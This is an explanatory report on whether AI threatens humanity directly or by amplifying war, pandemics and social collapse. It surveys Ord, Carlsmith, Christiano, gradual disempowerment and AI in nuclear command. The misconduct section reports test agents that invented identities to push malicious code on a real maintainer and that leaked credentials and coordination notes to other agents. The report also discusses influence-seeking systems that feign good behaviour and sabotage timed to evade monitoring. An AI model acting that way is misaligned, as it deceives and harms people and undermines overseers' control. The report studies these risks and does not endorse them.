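# AI as an existential risk factor or as a direct cause of catastrophe

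## What counts as a risk factor and what counts as a direct cause

Writers on threats to humanity's survival describe artificial intelligence (AI) in two roles. In some accounts, AI systems are themselves the threat because they escape human control, and people lose their power or their lives as a result. In others, AI makes an older danger worse, for example by helping a terrorist design a pathogen, leaving a general less time to check a false alarm, or weakening the institutions that would have coped with a crisis. The two kinds of account are compatible, but people disagree about which deserves more worry, and the answer affects what governments regulate and what funders pay for.

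Much of the vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The plainest case is extinction, but a collapse or dystopia from which humanity cannot recover also counts. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a ruined planet whose survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains". An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe.

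The bar for an existential catastrophe is high. The Black Death killed very roughly a tenth of the people in the world, and humanity recovered, as Ord noted in an early 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, place a disaster below the bar if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilisation, and still have, or can regain, a say in where it goes. So an argument that AI could cause terrible disruption falls well short of an argument that it poses an existential risk, and each step between the two needs its own support.

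### Risk factors and their size

Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from public health, where researchers divide ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking raises the odds of several diseases. In the same way, an existential risk factor is anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one itself, and a security factor is anything that lowers it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also counts things that weaken humanity's ability to respond as risk factors.

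Ord's standard example is war between great powers. Such a war, or just the fear of one, makes states build more weapons and cooperate less on everything else. To measure the effect, Ord imagines a button that guarantees no great-power war for a century, and asks how far total existential risk (the chance of an existential catastrophe from any source) would fall if someone pressed it. In symbols, for a factor F:

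contribution of F = P(catastrophe, with F as it stands) − P(catastrophe, with F at its minimum)

Ord estimated total risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 and guessed that the button would remove a tenth of it, or about 1 in 60. That is more than thirty times his upper bound of 1 in 2,000 for all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

This measure is useful because it gives risk factors and risks the same unit, so a peace negotiator and an asteroid tracker can compare their work. It depends on the assumption, explicit in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk*, that existential catastrophes differ in probability but are equally bad.

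How much a factor adds to existential risk also depends heavily on the size of the risks it acts on. Ord worked through this for climate change in the 80,000 Hours interview. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and extreme warming would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten, the combination adds only about 1 in 22,000, because Ord put the pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000. If ordinary warming strains governments enough to raise the largest risks, from AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth, that adds more than a full percentage point on Ord's figures. His own rough guess for climate change as a factor was lower, between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Ord suspects that most stories in which two disasters strike together, though vivid, describe very unlikely events.

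He also warns that the concept could distract people from specific dangers that hardly anyone is working on. Nearly every good cause, such as better education, lowers existential risk a little, so people may relabel the work they already liked as existential risk reduction.

### Direct causes and amplifiers

War between great powers can be both a risk factor for existential catastrophe and a direct cause of it. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022) describes three routes from great-power rivalry to existential catastrophe. Tension can worsen other risks even without a war. A war could itself kill everyone or damage civilisation beyond repair. A war could also leave survivors too weak to withstand later threats. poppinfresh estimates a 1% to 2% chance of existential disaster from great-power war before 2100, and a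 0.1% to 1% chance of a war that causes extinction on its own, but warns that the component estimates could easily change by a factor of ten.

AI is a direct cause of catastrophe when it ends human control or human life without a separate hazard such as nuclear war. It is an amplifier when it makes a separate hazard more likely, more severe or harder to recover from. This distinction is more useful than defining a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of catastrophe, because that definition also covers direct causes.

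In a catastrophe involving a pathogen, AI could be either an amplifier or the direct cause. It is an amplifier if a cult uses it to help make the pathogen, and the direct cause if AI systems that have escaped human control release the pathogen to remove opposition. Sienicki and Sienicki make nearly the same distinction between "AI-driven" risk, where a system's own decisions cause much of the damage, and "AI-enabled" risk, where AI adds to what a harmful user can do. They also have a third, "sociotechnical" category for harm that arises from interactions between people, institutions and machines, and they stress that all three overlap.

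### Where Ord put AI

Ord supplied the concept of a risk factor but mostly didn't apply it to AI. His book treats unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with what people want) as a risk in its own right, and gives it about a 1 in 10 chance of causing existential catastrophe within a hundred years. That is three times his figure for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. He concentrated on an AI system seizing control of the future because he found that route the most plausible. He also named two others, people gradually handing a growing share of power to AI systems and deliberate misuse of very powerful AI.

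It is uncertain how much of this the 1 in 10 covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) lists five things the figure might include. They range from systems that don't even try to follow their operators, through obedient systems in the hands of a malicious operator, to systems with no goals of their own that happen to destabilise nuclear strategy. The last of these is amplification, and MichaelA couldn't tell from the book which of the five Ord had counted. Calling the 1 in 10 a pure estimate of direct risk would therefore be too strong, though Ord plainly had direct risk most in mind.

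*The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's February 2024 update to his estimates, does treat AI as an amplifier of another risk, engineered pandemics. Language models make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and release pathogens. Ord didn't think this changed the nature of the threat, because biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. AI speeds up that spread, and as more people become able to cause a pandemic, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to.

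Ord said in that talk that the takeover scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to language models because they were "not (inherently) agents". An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. His description was fair for the leading systems of early 2024. Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, as Ord expected, so his remark is now little reason for reassurance about takeover. He left his overall estimate of the risk from AI at about 1 in 10.

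### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that war and pandemics would carry a 4% existential risk over some period in a world without AI, and that AI raises this to 6%. Suppose AI also carries an independent 5% risk of ending human control directly. The total risk is the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, which is 1 − (0.94 × 0.95), or 10.7%.

| | War and pandemics | Direct risk from AI | Total | Points saved |
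|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | |
| Without the amplification | 4% | 5% | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| Without the direct risk | 6% | 0% | 6.0% | 4.7 |
| Without either | 4% | 0% | 4.0% | 6.7 |

In this imaginary world, AI is both an amplifier and a direct cause, and its direct risk makes up roughly 70% of what it contributes. If AI instead raised the risk from war and pandemics to 12% and carried a direct risk of only 2%, amplification would be the larger part. Removing it would lower the total risk by 7.8 percentage points, while removing the direct risk would lower it by 1.8. Whether AI is "chiefly" an amplifier or a direct cause therefore depends on the relative size of the two parts, and showing that AI can amplify other dangers does not establish how large its direct risk is.

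The savings can't simply be added together. In the table, 1.9 and 4.7 add up to 6.6, a tenth of a point less than the saving from removing both, because preventing a war does no good in the cases where AI takes over anyway. The discrepancy is bigger for whole hazards. Abolishing war and pandemics would save 5.7 points and abolishing AI would save 6.7. These add up to 12.4, more than the entire risk, because both figures include the two points of amplification. Ord notes that risk factors in general overlap, so their contributions need not sum to the total.

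The example simplifies real cases in at least two ways. It treats the direct risk as independent of war, but a war could easily push states to deploy AI systems that they don't trust. The rise from 4% to 6% is also a net figure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could also help people plan and coordinate responses to existential dangers, which would make it partly a security factor. If so, the "minimum" in Ord's formula has to be defined carefully, because a world with no AI would lose the protection that a world with safe AI keeps.

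### Sudden and gradual

People often confuse the distinction between risk factors and direct causes with a second one, about pace. Either can be fast or slow, so there are four combinations.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct cause** | AI systems seize control within weeks, against people's will (takeover) | People hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back (gradual disempowerment) |
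| **Amplifier** | An attacker with AI assistance releases an engineered pathogen | Years of machine-made falsehood erode trust until governments cannot organise a response to the next pandemic |

Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive and accumulative risk, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), belongs mainly to this second distinction.

Confusing how fast a catastrophe unfolds with whether AI causes it directly leads to bad inferences. If AI abilities improve smoothly, that is some evidence against the sudden takeover in the top left cell. But it isn't evidence that AI only amplifies other dangers, because the gradual slide that Ord described needs no other hazard. It is also a mistake to assume that dangers amplified by AI must unfold slowly, since a nuclear exchange could start in an afternoon.

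### Sorting three existing lists

Sorting existing lists of AI dangers by whether AI acts directly or through something else shows how widely that distinction applies, though the lists were not built around it. The broadest is AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compiled in 2024. It gives ten arguments, with objections to each. The last column below shows how each argument is classified.

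| Argument | Reasoning | One of the objections | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build very capable systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose the future to them | It is unclear that AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans | Direct |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through better thinking and coordination; AI will be better at both | Elephants are far cleverer than beetles and have not obviously dominated them | Direct |
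| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people leave most decisions to it | People already use far superior software without losing power to it | Direct |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for human choice to count | AI may speed up human participation as well | Direct |
| Human non-alignment | People who agree on policy now might, with vastly more power, choose futures that others find catastrophic | The same goes for anything that empowers people | Unclear |
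| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Developing such a technology does not make its use highly likely | Amplifier |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work, so unwanted results are likelier, and powerful systems make them larger | People have long improved biological products without deep understanding | Unclear |
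| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition produces outcomes nobody wants, and AI intensifies it | AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations could go either way | Unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity production has large impacts too | Unclear |
| Expert opinion | Median members of several expert groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of around 5% | None of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead | No mechanism given |

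AI is a direct cause in four of the arguments and an amplifier in one, but that count means very little. AI Impacts cautions that the arguments often share scenarios and evidence, and the first four largely use different reasoning to reach the same outcome, a future that AI systems control. A single argument about catastrophic tools could account for more of the probability of catastrophe than those four combined.

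Some cases are hard to classify. In human non-alignment, a few people use AI to get what they want, with no escaped AI and no separate hazard of the usual sort. Competition between several parties could lead to war, or to people generally handing decisions over to machines. An AI system that nobody understands might pursue the wrong goal, or it might misread a radar screen.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four categories, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Rogue AIs are direct causes almost by definition. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, where AI seems only to amplify an existing risk, but also people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents and rulers who use surveillance to lock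 in their power. The AI race covers automated warfare, where accidents escalate before anyone can intervene, and companies that automate until they depend on their AI systems. Organisational accidents come earlier in the causal chain. If a laboratory lets a thief copy its model, whether a catastrophe follows depends on the thief and the model.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe an older grouping of AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and circumstances, with no accident and no malicious user. The latest International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, uses the similar headings of malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks. These categories are hard to sort into direct causes and risk factors because they are based on how the trouble starts, while that distinction concerns how it ends. Misuse tends to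 be a risk factor. A malfunction might be a direct cause, as when an AI system resists correction, or a risk factor, as when a faulty warning sets off a war. Structural and systemic risks are the hardest to place, because one change in circumstances can feed both kinds of danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of an AI arms race between states, which could raise the chance of armed conflict and also tempt each side to skimp on the precautions that keep its own systems under control.

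## How AI itself could end human control, suddenly or gradually

### The case for sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building one, so their argument doesn't depend on a malicious user or a freak accident.

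Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals into it directly, and quite different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training. Human evolution is a rough precedent. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people ended up wanting sex and sweet food, and they used contraception once they had invented it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to want strange things that nobody chose.

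Strange goals are dangerous partly because they would give a system that plans ahead a reason to seek power, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Money and computing hardware are useful for almost any goal, and so is making sure that nobody can switch the system off. People who might stop the system are therefore in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose that conflict as surely as the best human players now lose to chess programs. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular story of how a takeover would go, since a chess player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make.

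The weakest step in the argument is from goals that developers didn't quite intend to goals that leave no room for people. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier complains that they never fully explain some of their premises. AI development also differs from evolution in an important way, as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, because developers control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. A system with slightly wrong goals could still accept correction.

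Carlsmith also gives the best reply to this objection. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against people trying to fix it, so a mistake in its goals could be much harder to correct than an ordinary engineering fault. That is a good reason for extreme caution, but it doesn't show that extinction is nearly certain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

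Carlsmith, who wrote the report while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

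| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
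| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021 was about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, close to Ord's 1 in 10. His argument covers slow takeovers as well as fast ones, and it doesn't require one system to dominate the world, because premise 5 is about the combined power-seeking of many systems.

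Multiplying the figures does not assume that the premises are independent. Each probability is conditional on the premises before it:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

This is always valid, but the right conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge premise 5, for example, you have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everyone's incentives to prevent it. In that world, AI is probably either very hard to control or managed by careless institutions, and either problem would also make the next failure more likely. Someone who pictures today's world instead will choose too low a probability.

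Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A related problem is that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, but at 80% each they give only 26%. The conclusion could also come true even if some premises fail, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two.

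He tested the result by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version, and compression can also hide steps that must all happen. When he used low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Some of his doubts point towards a lower number, since he felt that very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong and noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it.

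Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of 9.9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about premises 3 to 5, especially whether people would notice trouble and correct it in time.

Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people before a disaster. These could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. People don't always build what they have an incentive to build. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have held off from cloning humans. But correction could fail if AI abilities grow very quickly, or if careful developers lose out to reckless ones. A system might also behave well for years after its release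 because it isn't yet strong enough to gain from misbehaving.

### Misconduct by current systems

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a set of hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that some of the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

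In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused, Out-Law reported. In a separate run, described in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, another Mythos 5 agent deliberately leaked its own account credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them. It later left them written instructions for coordinating.

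In August AISI was not yet sure whether the agents thought any of this was real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In published reasoning quoted by iTnews, one agent judged that the website it was using was probably genuine, but seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended. AISI saw no clear sign that the same conduct would occur outside tests, but warned that it could become more common as models become more capable and accessible.

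Anthropic found similar behaviour in separate incidents involving Claude. The model tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task.

This is decent evidence for part of Carlsmith's third premise, that developers can release very useful systems without having reliable control over how they pursue a task, but it is far from showing takeover. AISI had given the agents hacking tasks, left the internet open and switched off some safety filters. The agents acquired accounts and influence to finish those tasks, and nothing published suggests that they had a longer-term goal of gaining power. None of the attempts succeeded, AISI knows of no real-world harm, and an alert volunteer stopped the worst one. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth requires systems that people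 cannot stop even after that.

Other tests have been more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging research. But AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its current methods might not catch. Clean test results therefore provide the least assurance about the most dangerous systems.

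### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways an AI catastrophe could unfold, which could happen together. He doubted that it would begin with one malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

In one scenario, the problem is that AI is best at goals people can measure. Trial and error can teach a system to reduce the number of reported crimes much more easily than to prevent crime, and fewer reports might mean only that victims have given up on reporting. Institutions already tend to pursue the measure instead of what they care about, and more powerful AI makes this worse. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would create a false sense of security.

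For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system gets too complicated for people to reason about, so they need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI also aims at something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for much of the time they really are getting richer. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

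Current systems already show a mild form of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that they often try to look as though they have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. This reading is speculative, and developers can still catch many such failures. Christiano's story depends on people losing that ability as the work gets harder to check.

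The other story is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system seeking influence would perform well in order to be deployed. Testing for good behaviour may only reward systems that are good at seeming nice. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. These systems would make themselves useful at first. Eventually, society would depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from positioning themselves for the aftermath of a breakdown than from behaving well.

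Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, and the disruption would cause others to fail. The initial hazard would only trigger the breakdown. AI would prevent recovery, because capable, influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people couldn't get rid of them. He also described a version with no disaster, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

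One objection to both stories is that people would see the smaller failures and fix their cause. Christiano answers that if people deal with each small failure well enough, they may never get a medium-sized one frightening enough to justify giving up a profitable technology.

### Competing firms with no one in charge

Human control could also disappear without any AI system scheming for influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined software that automates management. Firms that use it decide faster, so their rivals have to adopt it or fall behind. The most automated mining, construction and manufacturing firms begin trading mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

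At first everyone benefits, because goods become very cheap. The low prices make it hard to bring a legal case against the firms, since antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. By the time people agree that the web of firms isn't serving them, they depend on it for basic needs and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. Production eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

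Critch then changed the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, so the stricter countries loosen theirs. The ending is the same each time because competition drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. This is the "agent-agnostic process" in the title, and it implies that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might change very little.

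An obvious objection to this scenario is that the firms' board members don't want to die. If their AI systems really did what they wanted, the systems would warn them, and the boards could ask governments to restrain every firm at once. Critch answers that each board might want the others to stop but be unable to stop alone. That is believable for hundreds of firms in dozens of countries, but less so if a few governments could impose a limit and all of them understood that the alternative was extinction. So the scenario seems to require either AI that misleads its owners or an extraordinary failure to bargain.

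### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended this kind of argument from firms to society as a whole. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible but more important influence because institutions cannot run without them.

Labour receives around 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms serve people because people have money, which most of them earn by doing work that firms need. If AI does that work more cheaply, people stop earning wages and lose the influence they have over firms as consumers.

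Culture has depended on people to sustain it, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss material could keep a destructive idea alive without human believers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that could tax AI companies and automate its police would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

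A loss in one of these can spread to the others instead of being corrected by them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state also regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the state.

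Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a worse one, in which AI-run activity outbids people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. They count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case. Both outcomes could happen without any AI system planning them, even if every system did the job it was given.

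This report classes gradual disempowerment as a direct cause because it can happen without a separate hazard. Others reasonably call it structural because changed incentives drive it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups it with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event brings it down, although gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it requires no such event.

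### Would people resist, and would owners lose control?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, new technologies have provoked organised resistance and political conflict, which could slow or reverse the slide. Jedlička argues that the scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse.

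That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would also affect politics and culture. But they mostly assume that resistance would be worn down, and don't explore what would happen if it were widespread and angry. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social upheaval.

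*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that losing wages isn't the same as losing wealth. Human owners of capital would still collect the profits, and AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the system, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide what culture to fund. The leaders of a few states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, then make a deal to prevent it. On this view, most people might well lose their influence, but a small group would keep theirs unless the AI was misaligned. The paper's guess is that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

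Part of the reply is that shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work. Christiano imagined investors who still own profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. Both replies are reasonable, but they are much more convincing if the AI is at least somewhat misaligned, which is the critique's main point.

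The critique also makes the strongest case it can for the opposite view. In its scenario, around twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they flatter users and play down long-term dangers, and many users prefer that. People who hand over more to AI get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify having done so. Those who want to keep control become a shrinking minority. Everyone has access to the truth, but too few people want it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats this kind of voluntary handover as the baseline outcome, even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users.

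The owners' objection therefore seems strong against the claim that every human would lose control, but much less reassuring for people who aren't owners. If a small group kept power permanently and used it badly, that could still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, a "world in chains", though humans would be ruling by means of AI. For AI to end human control altogether, the last owners would also have to lose control, and the case that they would still depends heavily on AI not quite doing what they want.

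## How AI could make war, pandemics and social collapse more likely

### Structural risk

AI can raise existential risk without having goals of its own and without anyone misusing it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI's dangers into accidents and misuse, because this draws attention mainly to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's plan. They added a third category, structural risk, for the pressures that can push even careful, well-meaning people to do dangerous things.

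They used the First World War as an illustration. On one account of its origins, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed.

Competitive pressure can also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected in time to stop. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. This was an accident, but other engineers under the same pressure might have made the same choice, so the same event can be both an accident and a result of competition.

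In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI well short of human-level generality could already act as an existential risk factor by intensifying rivalry between states, strengthening cyberattacks and spreading falsehoods. They described plausible ways each of these could raise existential risk but didn't estimate by how much. This is a serious gap because almost anything that affects politics has some effect on existential risk.

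### From military AI to nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Mobile missile launchers and submarines provide it because they are hard to find. AI that combines data from many sensors could make them easier to find, which would give their owner a reason to fire early in a crisis, before losing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI would have raised the risk of such a war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

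The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) expects the large, varied arsenals of advanced states to stay fairly secure in the near term. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The forecast for large arsenals is mildly reassuring about the largest possible nuclear war. But fear of losing an arsenal can be destabilising even when it is exaggerated, and SIPRI thinks China's worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for its nuclear build-up.

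A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can prepare to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. The United States and Russia already have this option, and their leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. The two countries own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that were on high alert in January 2026, out of about 12,187 worldwide, according to SIPRI figures in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026).

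Neighbouring nuclear states may have far less time to assess an attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025 with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles that used AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That was probably due more to the missile's speed and the short distance than to AI. Even so, the episode gives Pakistan an incentive to automate more of its response, and India would then have to plan around a faster opponent. AI could also give leaders more time to think by analysing sensor data faster.

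Haste is especially dangerous when the warning is wrong. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported an American missile attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. An officer with a more impressive system might find it harder to disagree with it. People tend to accept a machine's output uncritically, and SIPRI expects this automation bias to get worse when they can't see how the machine reached its answer. There have also been too few nuclear crises to provide much data for training such a system.

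AI's role in nuclear command still seems modest. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), reporting on SIPRI's latest yearbook, describes it as support work such as maintenance and monitoring. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human could still make that decision based on bad advice from a machine.

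The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces as arguably more worrying than AI in nuclear command. Some American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted cyberattack on one of those satellites, meant to help win a conventional war, could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

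### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally a random "accident" replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one.

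Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. All-out strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule.

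A larger test found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models recommended actions from a fixed list and answered each version of a question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

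The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine.

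The two studies' results may differ largely because of their design. Payne's models played to win a long contest against an opponent that was also escalating, whereas models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice. Neither study tested human players the same way, so neither can show that the models are more aggressive than people. The studies are weak evidence that AI would start a nuclear war, but better evidence that a general-purpose model's advice in a crisis could depend on a deadline or on chance, which is a good reason to keep such a model away from anyone with launch authority.

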